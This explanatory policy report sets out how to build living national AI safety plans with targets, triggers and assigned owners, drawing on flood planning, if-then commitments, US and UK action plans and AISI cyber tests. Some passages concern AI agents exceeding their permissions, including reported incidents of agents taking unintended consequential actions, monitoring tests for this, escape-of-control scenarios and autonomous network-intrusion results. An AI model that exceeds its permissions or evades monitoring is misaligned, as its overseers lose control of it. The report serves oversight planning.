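# National AI safety plans with targets, triggers and assigned actions

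## What a living national AI plan is

A living national AI plan is a government document that sets out a country's goals for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), what officials will continuously monitor, which measurements or events require them to act, and which authority takes each action. Officials revise the plan on a schedule, or sooner if certain conditions arise. The method is most developed in flood planning, where engineers must choose barriers and dikes decades before anyone knows how far the sea will rise.

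For AI, a living plan is still mostly a proposal, and no government can be assumed to have a complete one. Governments have many of the pieces, but in separate places. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists AI safety institutes that test models, duties on companies to report serious incidents, national risk registers and incident-response plans. A living plan would connect these, so that a test result from an institute would require a named minister to take a specific action.

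### The five parts

The first part, a target, is a stated result with a measure and a date, so that anyone can later judge whether the government achieved it. An indicator is a quantity or kind of event that the government tracks. A trigger is the reading or event at which a named authority must act, and an assigned action is what that authority must then do. The last part, review, is the arrangement for revising the plan.

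Drafters also need two numbers to place the trigger. The critical level is the indicator value that the country should not reach unprepared. The lead time is the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect.

Here is one row of such a plan, for the danger that an AI model guides an amateur through making a biological weapon. The row and its numbers are invented.

| Target | Indicator | Trigger | Assigned action | Review |
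|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2028, DNA suppliers refuse at least 95% of disguised test orders for dangerous sequences | Share of novices who finish a set laboratory task, on a harmless microbe, with the best available AI model as adviser (new trial every three months) | 20% of novices finish (critical level: 50%) | Within 30 days, the health minister orders all DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders; the medicines regulator inspects them (lead time: 12 months) | Every six months, and within 30 days of any trigger |

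Suppose 22% of novices succeed in the March 2027 trial. The plan has already settled that the government will act, so the minister signs the order in April, suppliers install the software, inspectors test it, and screening is running everywhere by April 2028. If the share of successful novices is still under 50% by then, the screening has arrived in time. If the drafters had set the trigger at 50%, the country would have been exposed for a year while the suppliers got ready.

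Every column matters. Without the trigger, nobody has to act on the 22% once it is reported, and without the named minister, each department can reasonably wait for another to act. The government answers for the target at the end of 2028 whatever AI models can do by then, whereas the trigger might never be met.

### How it differs from a strategy, a law and a risk register

A strategy sets a direction and some priorities. It may contain targets, but usually no measured result obliges a minister to carry any of it out. A document can also be called "living" without creating such an obligation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares how prominent AI frameworks allow for change. It records that NIST, the US standards agency, calls its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework a "living document" and numbers the current text version 1.0. That amounts to a promise of later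 versions, which provides for review at most.

A law creates duties and powers that courts can enforce. A living plan depends on law, since the minister in the example needs legal power to give suppliers orders. But a law can exist without a plan. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such reporting duties assume the government can trace, contain and repair whatever companies report, but don't specify what the government itself must do.

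A risk register is a list of dangers that officials score by likelihood and impact. A minister can learn from an entry how worried to be about a danger, but not when to act on it.

### Two ways of planning

Planning theorists call that idea "predict then act". The planner forecasts what will happen, ranks the dangers, and picks the policy that would work best if the forecast is right. Lempert and Miro, in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, describe it as a form of optimisation that works well when uncertainties are small. Much of government uses it without trouble.

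A plan based on a forecast does badly when the forecast leaves out something important. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Channel Tunnel. Most of the traffic studies ignored competition from cheap airlines and how ferry companies would change their prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. In the UK, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so officials were right to expect a pandemic. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations were ineffective because nobody had allowed for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms.

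AI fits such a register poorly. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Applying these cut-offs requires estimating when a danger will arise or how likely it is. Mengesha and colleagues note that expert timelines for advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude and that new abilities can appear abruptly.

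This situation is called deep uncertainty. It exists when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Marchau and colleagues place it at the far end of a scale of uncertainty. In the middle of the scale, a planner can attach probabilities to a few possible futures, or at least list the futures that matter. At the far end, there are too many plausible futures to list, or the planner knows only that the future is unknown. More research does not always help, since part of the disagreement may be about values.

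A living plan follows a "monitor and adapt" approach. Planners take some first steps now, decide in advance what they will do when conditions change, and watch for those changes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes the aim as policies that are "robust" over many futures, rather than the best policy for one. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes much the same approach for public bodies that use AI, with capability monitoring and conditional controls in place of a fixed set of compliance rules.

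This approach takes more analysis and upkeep. Marchau and colleagues think it is worth the effort when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the decision-maker has many options. National AI policy seems to meet all three conditions. But choosing indicators still requires prediction. The invented row is useful only if someone has already guessed that the danger runs through mail-order DNA. Triggers also create new disagreements about where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, and these can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations.

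### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

The most detailed instructions for making a plan of this kind come from Dutch water management. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two older methods into a ten-step process. One method provided the monitoring and triggers, and the other provided a way to sequence actions. They tried the process on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands.

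1. Describe the system and define success. For the lake, this meant no floods and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with a shortage about once in ten years at most and no harm to nature.
2. Compare the present and several possible futures with that definition, on the assumption that nobody adopts new policies. In the Dutch scenarios the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and a population of 16 million becomes either 12 or 24 million.
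3. Collect possible actions. Water managers could raise the lake in spring or let it fall further in a drought. Farmers could switch to crops that tolerate salt.
4. Estimate how long each action will keep meeting the definition of success. Haasnoot and colleagues call the end of that period the action's "sell-by date". Existing policy had about 30 years left. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres, which the existing infrastructure allows, would do until the 2050s, and raising it by 60 centimetres until 2070 to 2090.
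5. String the actions into pathways, so that a new action takes over when the previous one expires. The drawing looks like a metro map, with transfer stations where planners can change lines.
6. Pick two to four preferred pathways that suit people with different values. Believers in strong government would rather control water levels, and environmentalists would rather change what farmers grow. Both could accept more efficient water use as a start.
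7. Choose what to monitor (the "signposts", or indicators) and the trigger values at which contingency actions begin.
8. Write the plan. It separates what to do now from what can wait, and includes steps that keep later options open. For the lake, these were building rules that leave room for a much higher water level, which nobody expected to need before 2080.
9. Carry out the immediate actions and set up the monitoring.
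10. Keep monitoring, and start, stop, change or expand actions as the readings come in.

The later steps depend on the first. Later model runs showed that the estimate of 30 years matched a stricter standard than the planners had set, a shortage no more than once in 100 years. If the standard allows a shortage once in ten years, existing policy would last about 50 years. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose. It is then hard to tell whether an action is working, let alone when it will stop working.

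Their paper offers only modest evidence for the method. They simplified the case heavily, took the sell-by dates from expert judgement and earlier studies, and called the exercise a first tentative test. Any planning method is hard to test fairly, because that would require running a rival plan in parallel. Still, the Dutch government's Delta Programme adopted the approach and included the example in its guidance.

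### Why the trigger must come before the critical level

An action's sell-by date is when it stops being good enough. Most actions take time to carry out, so work on the next one has to start before that date. Auckland Council uses flooding to explain this to residents. When floods become more frequent than an agreed trigger, the council changes course to avoid reaching the threshold at which damage occurs.

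In London, the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier falls thirty years before the work has to be finished. The barrier closes against high tides, and it will have to close more often as the sea rises. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that closing too often leaves too little time for maintenance and may make the barrier unreliable. On current projections, a replacement or upgrade has to be working by 2070. The 2012 plan set 2050 as the deadline for choosing one. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review moved that deadline to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The same review allowed 10 to 15 years, instead of 5, for planning the upgrade of defences downstream of the barrier.

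A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* gives the general rule for placing triggers on the Thames. Engineers plot the indicator's expected rise and mark when it reaches the critical level. Counting back from there by the lead time gives a decision point based on the best estimate. Because the indicator may rise faster than expected, they count back further to an earlier decision point and place the trigger there.

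The Thames plan is probably the closest example of a working living plan in the public record, though it is for water, not AI. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes checking the indicators every five years and updating the whole plan every ten. The main decision points are dates that the agency can move after a review, rather than indicator readings that trigger action automatically. The plan was weak on assigning responsibility, and the agency's partners asked for clearer roles. According to a University of Southampton research project on the estuary, such a plan depends on someone detecting the acceleration in sea-level rise, someone deciding in time, and enough lead time remaining.

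The first condition is much harder to meet for AI. The sea rises gradually, and tide gauges record it. Other indicators in water planning are less reliable, and Haasnoot and colleagues warn that peak river flows vary too much from year to year to reveal a changing climate quickly. An AI model can gain a dangerous ability between one test and the next, so a check every five years would be far too infrequent.

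### If-then commitments

AI policy developed a similar structure in a different way. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on policies that tie a company's safety measures to what its models can do. He explained the idea to a wider audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September 2024). An if-then commitment specifies a capability and the safeguards that a developer must have ready once a model shows it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment, or even development, until they are.

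Karnofsky's worked example uses the same danger as the invented row above. The "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model.

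The decisive experiment would involve building the weapon, so testers use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology or laboratory work with a harmless substitute. A model that fails those is presumably some way from the tripwire. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by starting the "then" when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The Thames engineers reasoned the same way. The tripwire corresponds to their critical level, and the buffer to the distance between that level and the trigger.

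By September 2024 three companies had published detailed frameworks along these lines. OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk and promised not to deploy any that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. Anthropic defined ascending safety levels, loosely modelled on those for biological laboratories. Google DeepMind named "critical capability levels" but left the safeguards for each level to be chosen case by case. Sixteen companies had promised to produce similar frameworks. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) described significant interest from governments too.

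Part of the format's attraction is political, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can sign the same commitment. The second person thinks it will require little more than some testing. Karnofsky thought that voluntary promises would not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and that regulation would have to follow, perhaps in as little as two years. The format suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, because those harms may never reach a clear point that triggers action.

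*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), published two months earlier, examined how the US federal government would cope with an AI system escaping control, the theft of a powerful model, and AI help with biological weapons. Its recommendations included formal government plans for specific scenarios, with "red-lines" or "triggers" to show when officials should activate them.

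### What changes when a state makes the commitment

Mengesha and colleagues write that if-then commitments were "first proposed with nationstates in mind". That goes further than Karnofsky, who offered a framework that companies could adopt at once and regulators might enforce later. Most of the discussion in 2024 was also about companies. This matters because a state cannot simply copy a company's commitment.

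A company makes promises about its own conduct, and it has the model, runs the tests and can call off a release. A government mostly promises to change what other people do, which requires both information and legal power. Mengesha and colleagues summarize the state's role as "verify, compel, receive, act". Verification alone is a large task because companies publish different thresholds and outsiders can't reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

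On the other hand, a state can do things that no developer can. Karnofsky noted that tight enough controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for somebody with expert advice. A health minister might be able to impose those controls. The state also has to deal with models that are foreign, stolen or already free to download, for which withholding release is no longer an option. Its plan therefore has to assign actions for responding to harm as well as preventing it.

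Competition also affects companies and governments differently. Karnofsky suggested that early company commitments could include an escape clause, in case a rival without such commitments came close to building more capable models. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A government can remove much of this pressure at home by binding all companies at once. It has no such power over other countries, so the same argument for an escape clause applies between countries.

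For the same danger, a state's trigger will usually have to be set earlier than a company's, because a state can take longer to act. A company can withhold a model on the day a test goes badly, while a ministry that still has to obtain legal powers, hire inspectors and sign a contract with a laboratory may need a year or more.

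## Setting targets that can be checked

### Activity, output and outcome

Targets differ in how closely they relate to the harm a government wants to prevent. An activity target commits officials to doing something, such as publishing a report. An output target commits them to having something in place, such as a trained team. An outcome target commits them to a change in the risk itself, such as fewer successful attacks or a safeguard that holds when tested.

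The invented targets below all concern the danger that an AI agent working for a government department might do things that nobody authorised. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.

| Type | Target | Evidence that the government met it | How the danger could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Publish guidance on AI agents by March 2027 | The document | Departments ignore it |
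| Output | By September 2027, every department that uses agents has a trained monitoring team | Staff lists and training records | The team can't see what the agents are doing |
| Outcome | By December 2027, departments stop at least 90% of staged attempts by agents to exceed their permissions | Test results | Staff learn to recognise the tests |

AI plans consist mostly of activity and output targets, plus promises of money, which are even further removed from outcomes. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers promised an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The government could spend all of this money on time without anyone learning whether a biological attack had become less likely.

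Officials have good reasons to promise guidance rather than a fall in risk. A department can publish guidance on its own, whereas a fall in risk depends on companies, criminals and other governments. It can also publish the guidance before the minister who promised it leaves office.

It is also hard to tell from outcomes whether a programme has made a rare disaster less likely. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack is 1% a year, and a government programme halves it. The country's chance of going ten years without an attack rises from about 90% to about 95%. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about whether the programme worked from a decade without an attack. The auditor can check whether safeguards work when tested, which is why the target in the invented plan was for DNA suppliers to refuse disguised orders.

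Activity and output targets are still useful, though a plan shouldn't contain only these. A new team can't reduce a risk in its first few months, but somebody needs to know early on whether the government has hired it.

### Turning a vague aim into a target

In September 2026 the UK's AI minister told Parliament that "our ability to understand, secure, and control these systems must advance with them" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Few people would disagree with that aim, but it is too vague for anyone to show that the government had failed to meet it.

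To make the aim checkable, a drafter first has to pick one of the three verbs. "Control" is the natural choice, because Narayan went on to describe several incidents that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself had reported these incidents. The drafter then has to decide whose agents to cover. The British government can't promise much about agents that an American company runs in its own data centres, but it can make a promise about the agents its own departments use.

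The share of staged attempts that a department stops is a better measure than the number of real incidents, because testers know how many attempts they staged. The number of recorded incidents falls when staff stop reporting and rises when departments use more agents, whatever happens to the risk. Testers need to stage many attempts for the result to be reliable. If they stage only ten, a department that stops 80% of attempts on average has a 38% chance of stopping at least nine and appearing to meet a 90% target. If they stage 100, its chance of stopping at least 90 is below 1%.

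The words "advance with them" also matter because they make the aim relative to what AI models can do. According to Narayan, tests by the AI Security Institute showed that the length of cyber tasks that models reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Even if the length only doubled every five months, the tasks would be eight times as long in December 2027 as in September 2026. A department that catches this year's agents might miss most of what next year's agents do, so the testers have to use the most capable model available at the time of the test.

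The target also needs an owner. Under DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) already owns technology risks that are too big for a single department, and the examples include risks from the widespread adoption of generative AI. That official should not also mark the results, so the job of checking them goes to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. The finished target might read:

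> By 31 December 2027, departments that use AI agents will stop at least 90% of staged attempts to exceed permissions, each within ten minutes. Every quarter, the AI Security Institute stages at least 100 unannounced attempts using the most capable model available. The permanent secretary of DSIT answers for the result, and the National Audit Office checks it.

The 90% target is a guess until the first round of tests. If departments stop 30% of attempts in that round, reaching 90% within a year may be out of reach, and if they stop 89%, the target requires almost no improvement. The drafters could leave the number open, as long as they set a date for filling it in.

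All this covers one verb in one sentence, and only for the government's own computers. Each of the other aims in a minister's speech would need similar work, which may be another reason so few plans contain such targets.

### Counting completed actions

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists recommended actions. In the parts on AI science and evaluation, most actions have a lead agency, but few have a date or a measure of success. One exception is a checkable activity target for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the commerce department. It should hold meetings on AI evaluations at least twice a year. The action closest to AI safety, for the Pentagon's research agency to launch a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does) and control,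 is vaguer because almost any such programme would satisfy it.

Even the number of actions in the plan is open to dispute. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counts 103. A tally by department gives between 125 and 150, depending on how one counts joint work. For example, a hackathon for testing AI systems is a single bullet in the plan, but the tally lists it under each of the five agencies that should coordinate it. The tally also splits a bullet about the Federal Trade Commission in two, because it covers both a review of past investigations and a review of past orders. Any completion rate depends on such choices. Governments could avoid this dispute by numbering their actions.

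White House officials expected to implement the policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) gives the position after thirteen months, on 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
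| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

"Completed" here means that an agency had produced a public administrative output, so even the seven are not outcomes. Much of the plan's other progress also consists of outputs. CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how other agencies use them in buying AI or protecting infrastructure. The government's purchasing agency set up new ways for departments to buy AI. Congress's auditors then found that it and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. The energy department chose four federal sites for data centres, but none of the plan's sites has a completed data centre yet.

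On biosecurity, the part most relevant to the DNA example, the plan asked for DNA screening rules with real enforcement and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found neither, although it notes that some of the work may be secret. An older framework from 2024 still requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that attest to screening. This attestation is weaker evidence of screening than a supplier's refusal of a disguised test order.

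The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, has 50 recommendations. A year later the government published an online dashboard showing the progress of each action. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* credits the dashboard to the data science team at Number 10. The progress report published with it, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists 38 actions as met, or 76%. Having the government publish this record is a clear improvement on the American arrangement, in which outsiders had to assemble it. The Wilson Center wants Congress to require a regular public report on the US plan.

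The government both carries out the British plan and decides when an action is "met". It also matters which actions remain. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. In *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action* (2026), the trade association techUK argues more broadly that success will depend less on actions "completed on paper" than on whether people use AI across the economy and public services. The actions most closely tied to that, such as taking pilot projects nationwide, were among those still under way. Government research published the same week had found that businesses were adopting AI cautiously and unevenly. techUK makes this criticism even though it supports the plan and has joined its skills programme.

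The progress report supports techUK's point. It counts five "AI Growth Zones" (areas with easier planning and energy access for data centres) among the UK government's achievements, but also lists getting them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. Some of its figures come closer to measuring outcomes. For example, AI now assists with a third of the health service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. That figure measures use, but a patient would want to know whether doctors catch more cancers.

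Some of the plan's output targets are good. In January 2025 the UK government promised to expand the country's public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, which anyone with the baseline can check. The progress report's passage on safety has no comparable target. It lists £240 million for the AI Security Institute, more than 100 researchers and 30 models tested. The number of dangerous flaws that developers fixed because of those tests would be a better indicator of risk, though developers might not want to publish it.

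### An outcome target that failed

The UK government set an outcome target for digital security in its 2022 cyber strategy, which promised that all government organisations would be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. In January 2026, DSIT conceded in the introduction to the Government Cyber Action Plan that this was "not achievable" by then.

DSIT could admit this four years early because the government had started measuring. After 2022 it set up GovAssure, a scheme for assessing critical government systems. The first year's assessments found widespread weakness in basics such as tracking equipment and planning responses to attacks. DSIT also estimated that 28% of government technology was obsolete and so highly vulnerable. The target was useful even though the government will miss it, because officials could have listed GovAssure itself as an achievement if the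 2022 strategy had promised only to "strengthen resilience".

DSIT replaced the single promise with 21 outcomes and set milestones in three phases, which run to March 2027, to April 2029, and from April 2029 onwards. The implementation chapter contains no new date for making every organisation resilient. The closest equivalent is a last-phase milestone that two-thirds of the systems GovAssure assesses should meet at least 75% of the outcomes that apply to them in a national cyber security framework. This promise is much weaker, because a third of the assessed systems can fall short by any amount and the last phase has no end date by which the milestone must be met.

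The earlier milestones are firmer. By March 2027, 75% of organisations should keep an actively managed register of cyber risks, and by April 2029 every organisation should have a validated plan for restoring its services after a disruption. Each milestone is supposed to have a baseline, a target and a data source. Where DSIT has no baseline yet, it left the target percentage blank, as it did for the share of departments that reliably detect common and emerging threats. This is more honest than making up a number, but it lets DSIT choose targets it can easily meet once it has seen the results, and there is no separate deadline for filling in the blanks.

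A few of the outcomes are really outputs. The fifth, for example, is that the government has "visibility and understanding" of its critical digital assets. DSIT marks it in advance as achieved by the end of the first phase. The milestones for that phase are to state what proportion of critical and obsolete systems officials have assessed, to keep building capacity to help departments, and to stop departments diverting money from those systems. If the proportion were 20%, officials could meet all three milestones while knowing little about the other 80%.

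Some of this retreat may be justified. The promise to make every public body resilient covered schools, hospitals and councils that ministers do not run directly, and eight years was probably never enough time. The 2026 plan also has £210 million of central funding and assigns responsibility much more clearly. But the government could easily have kept the old promise, with a later date, alongside the new milestones.

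### Who checks the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed a set of voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after the government's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

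| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

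These commitments have dates and owners, which puts them ahead of much of the US AI Action Plan. In the new year it should be easy to find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But all five are activities or outputs, and the last is only an aim. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had tested any model.

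The companies mostly check themselves. Each hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling the standards due in January "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets the accounting rules and the filing date for financial reports, and penalizes lying in them.

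The government might still take on some of the checking. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that its task force formally adopted a charter in October, and The Straits Times reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Neither the charter nor the board makes the pledges binding. Gold and Talcott (2026) had raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* before the White House released the text.

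A better target is possible because the White House has said what the controls are for. The Jerusalem Post quotes it as saying they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could stage such attempts, much as in the British example above, and publish the share that each company's controls catch. The task force could then set a minimum share and a date for reaching it. A single percentage would reveal very little about where the controls are weak, though companies might still object that published results would help attackers.

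### How a target can distort the work

People responsible for meeting a target will work to improve the number, which may then become a poor measure of what it was meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in British monetary policy in the 1970s.

The simplest mistake is to measure progress towards a target by counting something easier. The UK government wants to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, and it reports its progress as more than a million courses delivered. But one worker can take several courses, and finishing a course doesn't prove that they have the skills. If officials try to raise the course count, they will favour short courses for people who were already keen. They could instead count workers and test a sample of them six months later.

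If a target requires two-thirds of assessed systems to reach a standard, the cheapest approach is to start with those that nearly reach it already. Old systems, which are the easiest to attack, then come last, and the government can meet the target without ever improving them. A separate minimum for the most critical systems would prevent this.

A DNA supplier can also pass a test without screening orders well. It could meet the 95% target in the invented plan by refusing almost every order, including those from hospitals. A second measure would prevent this, such as a rule that suppliers wrongly refuse no more than 2% of genuine orders. Staff could also learn to recognise the test orders and refuse those while missing orders from real criminals. Testers therefore have to keep changing the disguises and keep them secret, which costs money every year.

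The number of reported incidents is probably the worst thing to set a target for, because the easiest way to reduce it is to stop reporting. DSIT cites health service guidance on a "just culture", which is based on the principle that organisations learn of mistakes only when staff are not afraid to admit them. A minister who promised to halve reported AI incidents would work against that culture. It makes more sense to track the count without promising to lower it, and to set a target for how quickly departments contain each incident.

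A plan can also lead officials to favour whatever they can finish soonest. The Wilson Center found that American departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and techUK saw a similar pattern in Britain. The plans might have distorted priorities, or data centres might just take longer to build than strategies take to write. The second year should help show which explanation is right, since by then some of the guidance and selected sites ought to have produced something people can use.

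More measures would catch more of these tricks, but each one takes staff time. The Government Cyber Action Plan already has 21 outcomes and dozens of milestones, and a small agency could easily spend more effort on reporting its security than on improving it. A few outcome targets tested by an outside body are likely to be more useful than a long list that departments check themselves. For work that has to stay secret, such as some of the 33 American recommendations that outsiders could not verify, the outside body would need security clearance and a duty to report to legislators in private.

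## Monitoring AI capabilities and incidents

### From a test result to a minister

A trigger works only if someone takes the measurement and passes it to the authority that has to act. One organisation produces the data, the data reaches government, experts interpret it, and someone tells the minister. A plan can fail at any of these steps.

In Britain, there are few steps between testing AI for cyberattack capabilities and advising businesses. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the government has its test results from the start. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute then works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice to businesses. That advice is the last public step, and most businesses don't have to follow it.

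Each link adds a delay on top of the lead time. AISI tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. Ministers may have heard earlier, but a power company that relied on the public report learned what the model could do about two weeks after it went on sale.

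Some sources also give earlier warning than others. An early indicator, such as the share of novices who finish a laboratory task in the invented plan, rises before anyone is harmed. A late indicator, such as the number of patients with an unusual infection, rises only after harm has begun.

| Source | Who produces the data | How government gets it | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Institutes such as AISI and CAISI | Directly | Early |
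| Independent measures | Nonprofits such as METR | Mostly from publications | Early, but sometimes weeks after the test |
| Company disclosures | AI developers | Public reports and private briefings | Early, if they cover unreleased models |
| Incident reports | Developers, and sometimes victims | By legal duty in some places, otherwise voluntarily | Late for that incident, early for a worse one |
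| Economic data | Statistics offices and surveys | Official statistics and publications | Mostly late |

Early indicators produce more false alarms, because a model that can do something dangerous in a test may never do it outside the test. A plan that used only late indicators would avoid most of those alarms, but the assigned action would usually come too late.

### Tests by government institutes

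AISI bases its main trend on a set of self-contained cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. The institute estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

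In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is presumably the source of the minister's "five months". The older estimate implies that tasks get almost three times as long in a year, and the newer one almost six times. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Two models that AISI tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

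They were also close to the limit of what the test could measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time. If a plan had set its trigger at 24 hours on this set of tasks, nobody could have reliably determined whether a model had reached it.

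AISI also runs harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to break into a whole simulated network. The dates in this table are those of AISI's reports:

| Reported | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview becomes the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes it in 6 of 10 |
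| May 2026 | Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | The same version finishes it in 3 of 10, another first |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes it in 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the figure for the first version of Mythos Preview. The model had improved a month later, after Anthropic changed it without releasing a new model. A government that tests each model only once, at launch, would miss such a change.

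AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm and a design review by the NCSC. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168 of computing to solve it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." On the February trend, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles in roughly the time it took to build the test.

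The score also rose without warning. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, the next model that AISI tried, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. A trigger set at 20% of attempts succeeding would have given no more notice than one set at 90%. Counting partial progress would help give earlier notice, and AISI already does this for The Last Ones by recording how many of the 32 steps a model completes.

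An easier test can hide such a jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives GPT-6 Astra 100% on the firm's simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. Anyone who saw only those scores would think the models were nearly equal. Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's result three months later. The two evaluators used different targets, so both results could be right, but a minister would need someone to explain the difference.

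Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the Zero Energy result: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards seems right for an early indicator, since criminals will look for ways around them. The lack of defenders matters more, and AISI said in the spring that it was working to add active defences to its tests.

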